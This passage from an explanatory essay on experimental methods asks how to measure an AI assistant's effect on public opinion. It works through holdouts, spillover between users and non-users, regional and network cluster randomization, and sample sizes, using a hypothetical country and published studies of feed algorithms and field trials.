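The developer therefore needs about 19,600 held-out respondents to detect a 1-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so a 2-point difference would take only 4,900 respondents and a half-point difference 78,400. These figures count the people who answer the survey, not everyone in the holdout. In a country of 10 million adults, a 1% holdout has 100,000 members, and about a fifth of them would have to respond.

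Each interview costs money, so in practice the other group can't be infinitely large. With groups of equal size, the developer needs 39,200 people in each. Xu and colleagues give the general rule that the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of the sample that gets the new feature. An even split therefore gives the most precise comparison for a given number of interviews. But it would also keep half the sample off the assistant, so a developer who wants to inconvenience as few people as possible will accept a less efficient design.

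Polling the same people before the launch reduces the sample size needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers removes about half the variance, and roughly 10,000 held-out respondents are enough.

### Held-out people live among users

In 2026, 99% of people in the invented country use the assistant, so 99% of the average person's contacts and sources do too. The held-out group is at 47 + 0 + 3.96 = 50.96%, and users are at 47 + 2 + 3.96 = 52.96%. The difference is 2 points, while the total effect of the assistant is about 6 points.

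The lottery removes any difference the two groups would have had anyway, but spillover still cancels out of the comparison, as it did between users and non-users. A larger holdout would not help. If the developer held out 10% of the population, the groups would stand at 50.6% and 52.6%, still 2 points apart.

Adding respondents narrows the confidence interval without moving it toward the total effect. With 19,600 held-out respondents and a very large group of users, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.7 points. A reader who took this for the total effect would confidently rule out the true value of 6.

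The repeated polls don't solve the problem either. The held-out group moved from 44% in 2022 to 50.96% in 2026, but only 3 points of that change would have happened without the assistant. The other 3.96 came from the assistant through other people. The holdout data can't separate the two, so an analyst might conclude that all 6.96 points would have happened without the assistant.

A holdout estimate is a lower bound on the total effect if spillover has the same sign as the direct effect. But people sometimes react against what they hear, and then the estimate can be too high. Suppose using the assistant raises a person's own support by 2 points, but hearing the same polished arguments from everybody else irritates people and lowers support by 1 point once use is universal. The total effect is then 1 point. The held-out group stands at 46.01% and users at 48.01%, so the holdout estimate is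 again 2 points, twice the true effect.

| Spillover at universal use | Total effect | Holdout estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plus 4 points | 6 | 2 |
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Minus 1 point | 1 | 2 |
| Minus 3 points | −1 | 2 |

In the last row, even the direction of the estimate is wrong. The estimate is the same in every row, so we can't tell from the holdout which row the country is in.

A holdout also estimates the direct effect only at the level of AI use in the population around it. In the earlier variation where users have already heard the arguments their friends repeat, the total effect is 5 points, but a 1% holdout would give an estimate of about 1 point.

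The size of spillover depends on the behaviour, but it can exceed the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections, in which researchers randomized messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million Facebook users. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and led another 280,000 to vote through their friends. The researchers measured the second number by comparing friends of people who got the message with friends of people who did not. The influence passed only between close friends, and voting is different from changing one's mind.

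The developer could try the same method. If each person has ten contacts who matter, about one person in ten has at least one contact in the 1% holdout. A user with one held-out contact hears from nine users instead of ten, which lowers support by 0.4 points. Detecting a difference this small takes about 122,500 respondents with a held-out contact. The developer would then have to multiply the result by ten to estimate the effect in a world with no users, assuming that spillover increases linearly with the number of contacts who use the assistant. Assigning whole communities to go without the assistant creates a larger contrast in exposure.

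### Twitter's holdout

Twitter, now called X, ran a holdout for years on a system that affects what political material people see. When it introduced machine learning to rank the home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Another 4% of accounts got the new feed and served as the comparison group. Twitter assigned new accounts at creation and never changed the assignment. It compared users by their original assignment, so those in the comparison group who switched the ranking off for a while still counted as part of that group.

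Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) analysed data from this experiment for April to August 2020 in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. The control group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, about a hundred times the 19,600 in the calculation above. For tweets by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, the researchers computed an amplification ratio, which compares a tweet's chance of reaching someone with the ranked feed to its chance of reaching someone in the control group. A ratio of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means twice the reach with the ranked feed.

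In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. The difference in Germany was not significant. The ranking did not favour the far left or far right over moderate parties. All of these figures describe what people saw. The researchers did not measure opinion in this holdout, which is the largest and longest discussed here.

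Huszár and colleagues note that the control group can never be isolated from the ranking, because people on the old feed still see posts that their friends found through the new one. They expect this to shrink the measured differences, so their figures probably understate the true effects. This is a reasonable guess for reach, because if the ranked feed shows a politician's tweet to more people, more people will retweet it, and it will also reach more of the control group. The direction of the bias is less certain for opinion, as the backlash case shows.

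The treatment also changed over the years. Twitter used the differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the comparison is between the old feed and the one the company had built by 2020. This would suit a holdout meant to measure an assistant's whole influence, because the inaction baseline is a world without any version of the assistant.

A more awkward limitation is that Twitter's holdout covered only the ranked timeline. People in the holdout still received algorithmic recommendations in search, in notifications and on the Explore page. Similarly, someone kept off a company's chatbot could still read that company's AI summaries above search results.

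### Switching a feed on and switching it off

Twitter began its holdout when it introduced algorithmic ranking. Researchers who start later have to study people who have already used the system, and that prior exposure matters a great deal. The best evidence comes from the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one, so the researchers could run their experiment without the company's help.

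The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, surveyed them, randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 of them answered a final survey. At the start, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it and one on switching it on for people who had not.

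The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean a move in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Seeing investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
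| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Use of the platform | 0.140 | −0.055 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would be a shift of 6 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, where the standard deviation is 50 points. The raw differences on some single questions were about that size. For example, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

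This estimate may be too high. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Statistically significant results from experiments with limited power tend to overstate the true effect. The confidence interval for the combined index runs from 0.04 to 0.21, or about 2 to 10 points on the same question. The null result for switching off is firmer because it comes from three times as many people.

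The accounts people follow partly explain the asymmetry. Some participants let the researchers record their feeds through a browser extension. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who had switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. They still follow those accounts when they stop using the algorithm, so their chronological feed differs from the one they would have had if they had never used it. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed off it.

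People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have reacted differently to the same posts. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on recorded traits, but those traits did not include personality. Users have to choose to leave the default algorithmic feed, so many in the chronological group had probably seen it before, and the group was not truly never-exposed.

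The same logic may explain a null result. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and detected no effect on eight measures of attitudes.

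The experiments tested only what happens when people stop using an algorithmic feed, because every participant had been using one before the start. Many readers nonetheless took the results as evidence that feeds do not change minds. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. In the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), they suggest that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, or that people have other sources of information. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that the feed experiment could not capture how ranking changes what everybody posts, which is another form of spillover because both groups read those posts.

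A holdout that begins in 2026 for an assistant that people have used since 2022 would have the same problem. Suppose the developer in the invented country switches off the assistant for a random 1% of users then, and half of the direct effect persists. The holdout group keeps 1 point of the 2-point direct effect, as well as the spillover, so it is at 51.96%, compared with 52.96% for users. The estimated effect is 1 point, while the true effect is 6. If the direct effect persists entirely, as it seemed to on X over seven weeks, the estimate is zero.

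Waiting helps only if the old influence fades. Suppose it halves every year after the switch-off:

| Time since the switch-off | Gap between users and held-out people |
|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.18 points |
| 3 months | 0.32 points |
| 1 year | 1 point |
| 4 years | 1.9 points |

Detecting the gap at three months would take more than 190,000 held-out respondents, so an experiment of ordinary size and length could easily miss a lasting effect of the assistant on its users. After four years, the measured gap would be approaching the direct effect alone.

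### What held-out people do instead

Many people who can't use an assistant will put their questions to a search engine instead. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with internet search in Britain. The study was motivated partly by a survey after the 2024 general election, which suggested that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

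In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each then researched two of the four topics, leaving the other two for comparison, and rated the statements again. The researchers randomly assigned 584 people to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 to use a search engine. Research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. This effect was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02.

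The trial also asked about political views. Researching a topic moved participants towards progressive positions by 0.23 on the same kind of scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was again 0.02. A holdout that compared these two groups would have found no effect on opinion, even though both had changed their views. This comparison therefore measures the effect of chatbots relative to search, not relative to nothing. It also can't rule out a modest difference between the two, because the interval for political views runs from −0.12 to 0.16, and the upper end is more than half the effect of doing the research.

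Luettgau and colleagues note that their participants used search without AI, whereas most search engines now offer AI-written summaries. Since most American adults read those summaries, a held-out person who turns to search will often get an AI answer anyway, possibly from the same company's model. Others will open a rival assistant. In the invented country, the estimate from the 1% holdout depends on what held-out people use instead, though the total effect is 6 points in every row below.

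| What held-out people do | Their support | Holdout estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Do without AI | 50.96% | 2 points |
| 30% secretly use the assistant | 51.56% | 1.4 points |
| All read AI search answers with half the direct effect | 51.96% | 1 point |
| All use a rival with the same lean | 52.96% | 0 points |
| All use a rival that lowers its user's support by 1 point | 49.96% | 3 points |

Analysts can correct for secret use if they know how common it is. Dividing 1.4 by 0.7, the share of people who complied, gives the direct effect of 2 again, as long as being in the holdout affects opinion only through use of the assistant. In the X experiment, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed, and a similar correction hardly changed the results.

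Dropping the secret users instead can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that, without the assistant, 54% of them would have supported the policy, against 44% of the other held-out people, which averages to the usual 47%. If the analyst removes the secret users, support in the rest of the holdout is 47.96% and the estimate rises to 5 points. This is closer to the true total effect than the estimate of 2 points, but only by luck. If the two figures were swapped, the compliant group would have supported the policy more than average, and the estimate would be negative.

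### Dropout, refusal and the price of going without

People can also leave the survey. Suppose that a fifth of the held-out group gets fed up and stops answering, and that support among those who leave is 10 points lower than among those who stay. Support among the remaining members is then 52.96%, the same as among users, so the estimate is zero. In the X experiment, 22.7% of the people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. The researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have moved the results and concluded that it made no meaningful difference. A years-long ban on a tool that people use for work every day would probably drive away many more.

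A related problem is that people may refuse to enrol. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had this problem when it tested how much AI tools speed up software developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that its data were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up, since the developers who refused may be the ones who gain most from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part.

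Suppose half the people in the invented country are heavy users, whose own use moves their opinions by 3 points, and half are light users, whose own use moves theirs by 1 point. The average effect is still 2 points. If only light users agree to risk being assigned to the holdout, the estimate is 1 point. Randomizing volunteers makes the comparison among them fair, but the estimate applies only to people like them.

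Paying people can persuade more of them to give up AI assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned ChatGPT users to abstain from AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 2,895 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to abstain for $40 a week. Anyone who valued the assistant at more than that would not have joined. Paying 19,600 held-out people at the same rate would cost about $41 million a year. The researchers recorded the date when a participant first broke the promise to abstain. They also found that abstaining reduced loneliness, so going without an assistant may change people in ways unrelated to its political slant.

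Whether a company should hold people out at all is a harder question than what to pay them. In the invented country, a held-out person would miss the assistant's correction of the hospital rumour and might lose work to colleagues who have the assistant. In the British trial, people with chatbots finished their research 6–10% faster. The burden also grows as schools and employers come to assume that everyone has the tool. But nobody knows before the launch whether the tool does more good than harm, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who waits. Twitter's control group gave up very little because its members could still use Twitter.

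Asking people for consent respects them, but it introduces the selection problem and tells them what the experiment is about. Drawing accounts at random without asking gives a representative group, but it deprives people of something useful for years without their agreement. The developer could spread the burden by rotating people through the holdout for a year each, but everyone after the first group would already have used the assistant, so the problem of persistent earlier influence would return.

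### What companies have learned from long experiments

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared what they knew about whether a few weeks are enough to measure long-run effects. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of them short, and use the results to guess at long-run effects.

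The participants broadly agreed that short and long experiments usually point in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The size of an effect is less stable. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effect of showing more advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common reasons. People may respond strongly to something new and then lose interest, or they may need time to get used to it before it has its full effect.

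Reversals of direction are rare, but the best-known example is worrying for information quality. Facebook gave a random group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout", a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that push down low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more common, along with aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments. An assistant whose answers are pleasing but unreliable could plausibly follow the same pattern, with users trusting it at first and discounting what it tells them later.

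The statistical shortcuts, like the holdout, miss the effects people have on one another. Huang and colleagues developed a method that predicts the long-run effect of a lasting change from early data. In two experiments at the Chinese platform WeChat, each with more than a million users, it had 59.8% less bias than two simpler methods. But it assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. In the invented country, even a perfect prediction would give 2 points.

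Workshop participants concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. But the evidence for this concerns clicks, visits and revenue, and they noted that little systematic evidence on how effects develop over time is public. Sigerson and colleagues also left out methods for estimating the combined effect of many product changes, with or without a holdout. A developer needs such an estimate to know how several years of successive assistants have shifted public opinion.

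## Randomizing communities or regions

A holdout of individuals measures only the 2-point direct effect, because held-out people live among users. If the developer withholds the assistant from whole regions instead, most of the people around a held-out person also go without it, so the comparison captures much of the spillover. This design, called cluster randomization, assigns groups at random and gives everyone in a group the same condition.

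The invented country has 40 regions of equal size. Suppose the developer had launched the assistant in 2022 in 20 of them, chosen at random. If people heard only from others in their own region, the assistant would not have affected opinion in the other 20. By 2026 support would have averaged 53% in the regions with the assistant and 47% in the others, and the 6-point difference would be the total effect.

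This result assumes what statisticians call partial interference. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes this as a population divided into groups, where people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. This may be a reasonable assumption for an infection on a set of islands, but opinions cross regional borders much more easily.

### Leakage between regions

Say that 80% of a person's contacts and sources lie inside their own region and the other 20% are spread evenly over the country. Half of those outside contacts then have the assistant, wherever the person lives. In a region with the assistant, e is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and in a region without it, e is 0.1. Support is therefore:

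with the assistant: 47 + 2 + 4 × 0.9 = 52.6%

without it: 47 + 0 + 4 × 0.1 = 47.4%

The difference between regions with and without the assistant is 5.2 points (2 + 0.8 × 4), which is 0.8 points less than the full effect of 6. The shortfall arises because spillover crosses borders, raising support in the regions without the assistant, while the regions with it receive less spillover than they would if every region had the assistant.

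In general, the estimate is the direct effect plus the inside share times the spillover, so leakage moves it from the total effect towards the direct effect. This makes the estimate too low if the spillover is positive and too high if it is negative. Here are the four cases from the discussion of holdouts, with the regional estimate added.

| Spillover at universal use | Total effect | Individual holdout | Regions, 80% inside |
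|---|---|---|---|
| Plus 4 points | 6 | 2 | 5.2 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minus 1 point | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Minus 3 points | −1 | 2 | −0.4 |

The regional experiment's estimate is closer to the true effect in every row with spillover, and in the last row it has the correct sign.

But 80% is probably too high. National newspapers and broadcasters send the same material to every region, so any effect the assistant has on their journalism reaches both halves of the experiment and cancels out. If national media make up a quarter of what people hear, and the rest still divides 80 to 20, the inside share falls to 60% and the estimate to 4.4 points. If shared online platforms make up another quarter, the inside share falls to 40% and the estimate to 3.6 points.

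Migration reduces the measured difference further. People who move keep friends in the region they left, and some change condition. Suppose a tenth of the population moves during the study and half of the movers end up in a region of the opposite kind. If an analyst compares people by the region where they started, as the lottery requires, the difference shrinks by another tenth, from 3.6 points to about 3.2.

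Some of the spillover may not vary between regions. If the assistant changes what voters ask for, the national parties may rewrite their programmes, which are the same in all 40 regions. A country has one national climate of opinion at a time, so randomizing within the country cannot expose some people to it and not others, however many regions are included. Only randomizing among countries could, but it is unclear who could run such a trial, and countries share languages, platforms and news agencies, so effects could still spread between them.

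### Varying the share of people who get access

Regional assignment gives a single estimate, 5.2, without showing how much of it is spillover. Vaccine epidemiologists have the same problem, and Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 design addresses it by randomizing twice. The first round assigns each group a coverage level, and the second decides which individuals in the group get the vaccine. Economists call this a randomized saturation design.

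Applied to the invented country, the first lottery could put ten regions at each of four levels of access: none, 25%, 75% and everyone. With 80% of contacts inside the region, the polls in 2026 would show:

| Share of the region with access | Support among users | Support among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% |
| 25% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
| 75% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| Everyone | 52.6% | – |

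Reading across a row gives the direct effect of 2 points. Reading down the last column shows non-users' support rising by 0.8 points for each additional quarter of the region covered. This rise is entirely spillover, because none of these people use the assistant. Unlike a holdout, this design can show whether spillover is positive or negative. It can also show whether the response to coverage is linear. If the gap between users and non-users shrank as coverage rose, that would suggest the assistant's arguments have less effect on people who have already heard them from friends.

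A trial of a maternal and child health programme in Honduras used such a design, randomizing villages to a dosage and then households within them. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* defines three effects that the design can estimate, and its "total effect" compares people who got the programme in an intervention village with people in a control village. In the invented country, that would be 51.8 − 47.4 = 4.4 points for a region with 75% access. This is not the total effect of universal use, so anyone carrying over numbers from this literature needs to be careful with the term.

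Collecting this extra information reduces precision. *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) shows that designs that are better at identifying spillovers have less power to detect an average effect. Regions at 25% and 75% help show the shape of the response, but they contribute less to the contrast between everyone and no one. If the response is a straight line, the smallest effect that the experiment can reliably detect with the levels above is about a quarter larger than with 20 regions on and 20 off. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that two-stage trials are "rarely conducted or justified".

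### What happened in 653 Kenyan villages

Economists have run such an experiment in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages and some 280,000 people (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*). The researchers randomized 68 groups of neighbouring villages to high or low saturation, then gave the transfers to two thirds of the villages in the high groups and one third in the low groups. They also randomized the order in which villages were paid. In a treated village, every household poor enough to qualify received the money.

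Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, a gain roughly as large as the recipients' own. Comparing recipients with their neighbours would have shown almost no effect, even though the programme had raised spending across the whole area.

The effects also crossed village boundaries. The average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages, and local businesses' revenue depended mostly on how much money had arrived nearby, whichever village it went to. Egger and colleagues warn that the common design of randomizing villages and assuming no spillover between them may be wrong in densely populated places. They instead drew rings around each village and estimated how the money arriving in each ring affected people in the middle. They chose the number of rings with a statistical criterion, which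 kept only the innermost, up to 2 km, for nearly all outcomes.

Spillovers limit this method more for opinion than for spending. If every transfer had affected every household in the area to some degree, the estimates would have omitted that shared "ambient" effect. The researchers thought that some villages were far enough from the money to be clean controls, and that any remaining bias probably made their estimates too small, because the spillovers they found had the same sign as the direct effects. Money spent at a local market tends to stay nearby, but an argument read on a phone can spread over any distance, so there may be no region far enough away to be a clean control for an assistant.

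### Clusters drawn from a social network

If people have many contacts outside their own community or region, the researcher can define the clusters by the contacts themselves. In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) aim to compare a world in which everybody has a service with one in which nobody does, although every real person lives in a mixture of both. Their method divides the network into clusters of closely connected people, assigns each cluster to have the service or not, and then counts only the people whose surroundings are close enough to one of the two worlds.

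The researcher has to decide how many of a person's contacts must share their condition for that person to qualify for the analysis. The strictest of the simple rules requires all of them to, while a looser one might require 80%. If each individual is assigned by a separate coin toss, someone with ten contacts almost never meets the strict rule, since the chance that all 11 people get the assistant is 1 in 2,048. If the 11 people belong to only three clusters, each assigned as a unit, the chance is 1 in 8. The analysis then weights each person by the inverse of their chance of qualifying, so that people who seldom qualify because their contacts are scattered over many clusters aren't underrepresented. With single-person clusters, the variance of the result can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. Ugander and colleagues prove that, in networks whose neighbourhoods don't grow too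 fast, well-chosen clusters limit this growth to linear.

Looser rules keep more people in the analysis but introduce some bias. Suppose only ten contacts matter in the invented country, the developer randomizes individuals, and the analyst accepts anyone with at least eight contacts in their own condition. About 5.5% of people qualify. On average, 82% of their contacts share their condition, so the estimate is 4.6 points. That is better than 2, but it comes from a small and scattered part of the sample.

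The rules also treat influence as stopping at a person's contacts. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) argue in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* that this contradicts the usual reason for expecting spillover, because if my behaviour responds to my friends' behaviour, theirs has already responded to their friends'. When nearly everyone belongs to one connected network, no experiment can observe the two universes directly, so they aim to reduce bias rather than remove it. In their simulated networks, assigning clusters reduced bias greatly without adding too much variance, and it helped most where people's friends tended to know one another and influence was strong. Restricting the analysis to people in suitable surroundings reduced bias further, but often lost so much precision that the simple comparison had the smaller overall error.

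*Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) extends a mixed design that Saveski and colleagues proposed in 2017 to detect spillover. Some clusters get one condition as a whole, while in others a lottery assigns individuals. The paper combines the two results to correct for leakage between clusters. In the invented country, the individual lottery would give 2 points and the regional one 5.2. If 80% of contacts lie inside the region, the 3.2-point difference is 80% of the spillover, so the full spillover is 4 points and the total effect is 6. The correction is exact only if the response is linear and the assumed share of contacts inside the region is right. If the true share were 60%, the regional estimate would be 4.4, and an analyst who still assumed 80% would calculate a total effect of 5 instead of 6.

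All of this requires a map of who influences whom. A social network can approximate one from its friend lists, but a company that runs just an assistant sees only conversations between individual users and the assistant. It would have to buy or guess the map, which would still omit the influence of national media.

### Rollouts that reach every region in the end

A developer who doesn't want to deny anyone the assistant permanently can randomize the order in which regions get it. Suppose forty regions get access in random order, ten each January from 2022 to 2025. From January 2022 until January 2025, the regions still waiting are the control group for those that have started.

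Such a design identifies the effect of having had the assistant for a given time only while some regions are still without it. If the 6 points build up evenly over four years, each region gains 1.5 points a year, leaving leakage aside. Just before the last regions start, the first have had three years of use and stand 4.5 points higher. After that, every region has the assistant. By January 2026 the first regions have gained 6 points and the last 1.5, so the gap is still 4.5, and the analyst has to extrapolate to estimate the effect of a fourth year of use.

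The analyst can also go wrong by using the early regions as controls for the late ones. During 2025, the assistant raises support in the last ten regions by 1.5 points, on top of the national drift. It also raises support in the first ten by 1.5 points, because its effect there is still growing. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated first-year effect of zero. The comparison is valid only if the control regions haven't started or the effect in them has stopped growing.

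### How many regions it takes

People in the same region resemble each other, so a thousand interviews in one region carry less information than a thousand spread over the country. Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, give the standard formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of respondents per cluster, and ρ (rho) is the share of total variance in answers that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the number of independent respondents who would be equally informative.

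With 40 regions of 1,000 respondents and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21, so the 40,000 interviews give about as much precision as 1,900 independent ones. If 20 regions have the assistant and 20 don't, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 1/√1,900, or 2.3 percentage points. The smallest effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times that, about 6.4 points. This is larger than both the true effect of 6 points and the 5.2 points that remain after leakage.

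Even a ρ of 0.02 means that average support varies between regions with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Twenty regions drawn by lot can easily differ from the other twenty by 2 or 3 points before the experiment starts. Interviewing more people in each region barely helps, since the detectable effect only falls from 7.6 points with 100 respondents per region to 6.3 with 10,000. Adding regions helps more. Detecting 5.2 points would take 61 regions of 1,000 respondents, and detecting the 3.2 points left after accounting for national media, platforms and migration would take about 160. An analyst who ignored the clustering would think that the experiment could detect 1.4 points. Arceneaux and Nickerson warn political scientists about this error, which makes results look too precise even when ρ is low.

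Measured values of ρ vary widely with the question and the kind of group. Arant, Larsen and Boehnke (2021), in *Acceptance of Diversity as a Building Block of Social Cohesion*, surveyed 2,869 people in Germany and found 0.02 for political orientation across the 16 federal states. *Local Characteristics Shape the Intended Political Behaviours of Adolescents* reports values from 0.006 to 0.183 for young people's political intentions, with groups such as schools. *Citizens and conspiratorial anti-science beliefs* reports that about 24% of the variance in those beliefs is between European countries. The table repeats the calculation with each value for 40 clusters of 1,000 respondents.

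| Question and grouping | ρ | Interviews are worth | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining in legal, informal political activity (adolescents) | 0.006 | 5,700 | 3.7 points |
| Joining a political organisation (adolescents) | 0.009 | 4,000 | 4.4 points |
| Political orientation, German states | 0.02 | 1,900 | 6.4 points |
| Taking part in illegal protest (adolescents) | 0.101 | 390 | 14 points |
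| Voting in elections (adolescents) | 0.183 | 220 | 19 points |
| Anti-science beliefs, European countries | 0.236 | 170 | 22 points |

The figures for adolescents are only a rough guide, since schools are smaller than regions and may select similar pupils. The German value is also uncertain because it comes from only 16 groups. Some published values are too high. Interviewers influence the answers they record, and in face-to-face surveys each interviewer usually works in one area, which makes neighbours look more alike than they are. When Zins and Burgard separated interviewer effects from area effects in the European Social Survey, the average design effect fell from 2.08 to 1.73 in Germany and from 2.62 to 1.14 in the Czech Republic. Still, the last row shows that an experiment on countries could detect little, even if 40 governments took part.

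The one effective remedy is to ask the same poll question in every region before the launch. If regional averages in 2022 and 2026 would have a correlation of 0.9 without the assistant, adjusting for the earlier poll removes 81% of the variance, and the detectable effect in the 40-region experiment falls from 6.4 to 2.8 points. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls only to 4.6. Regional differences in opinion are often old and stable, so a correlation of 0.9 is plausible for a familiar issue, though not for a new one.

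Using many small clusters also helps. With a ρ of 0.02, 3,000 interviews, five in each of 600 villages, can detect an effect of 5.3 points, which is smaller than 40,000 interviews across 40 regions can detect. But a village contains much less of what its people read and hear than a region does. *Causal Inference under Network Interference* states that, in general, larger clusters reduce bias but increase variance. This trade-off is especially bad for opinion experiments, because only countries are large enough to contain public debate.

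### Trials that randomize access to AI

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes a registered trial of Farmer.Chat, a chatbot that gives farming advice, in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Half of the villages get help installing it, and a separate lottery decides which villages see a motivational video. The researchers randomized villages rather than farmers to limit spillover, and they plan to measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income until 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI*, a 2026 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a sister trial in Ethiopia that covers 317 villages and about 2,600 farming households. A third trial, in northern Nigeria, assigns 240 maize-growing villages to four versions of an AI advisory service. It measures farmers' trust in the advice, which is an opinion about the tool rather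 than about public affairs.

Education researchers also randomize access to AI, but they do so to measure learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. They then tested the students without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had been given access scored higher on both tests, though the gain was smaller after a week.

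The trials that do measure political outcomes randomize individuals. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) recruited about 3,000 students at two universities in Benin around the presidential election of April 2026. Two thirds of them got encouragement and paid access to a chatbot on WhatsApp, and the researchers planned to measure political knowledge, policy positions, trust in institutions and votes. *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao et al., 2024) describes a plan to give different AI tools to 12,000 people in Latin America and follow their political attitudes for several weeks. In both designs, people with and without access can talk to each other, and in Benin they almost certainly will, because the students share two campuses and a messaging app. The estimates will therefore be closer to a direct effect than to a total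 one.

None of these trials therefore measures how an assistant affects the political opinions of a whole community. Adding a few opinion questions to a village trial would cost little, but a chatbot that gives advice about fertilizer is unlikely to change the answers much.

### Switching an assistant off for a region

The developer could block accounts and internet addresses in the chosen regions, or a government could order it to, but neither has much reason to. The developer would lose customers to rivals, and the government would have to explain to half the country why its schools and businesses must do without a tool that the other half has. Unlike an individual holdout, which people can decline to join, a regional one leaves them no way to opt out except by moving.

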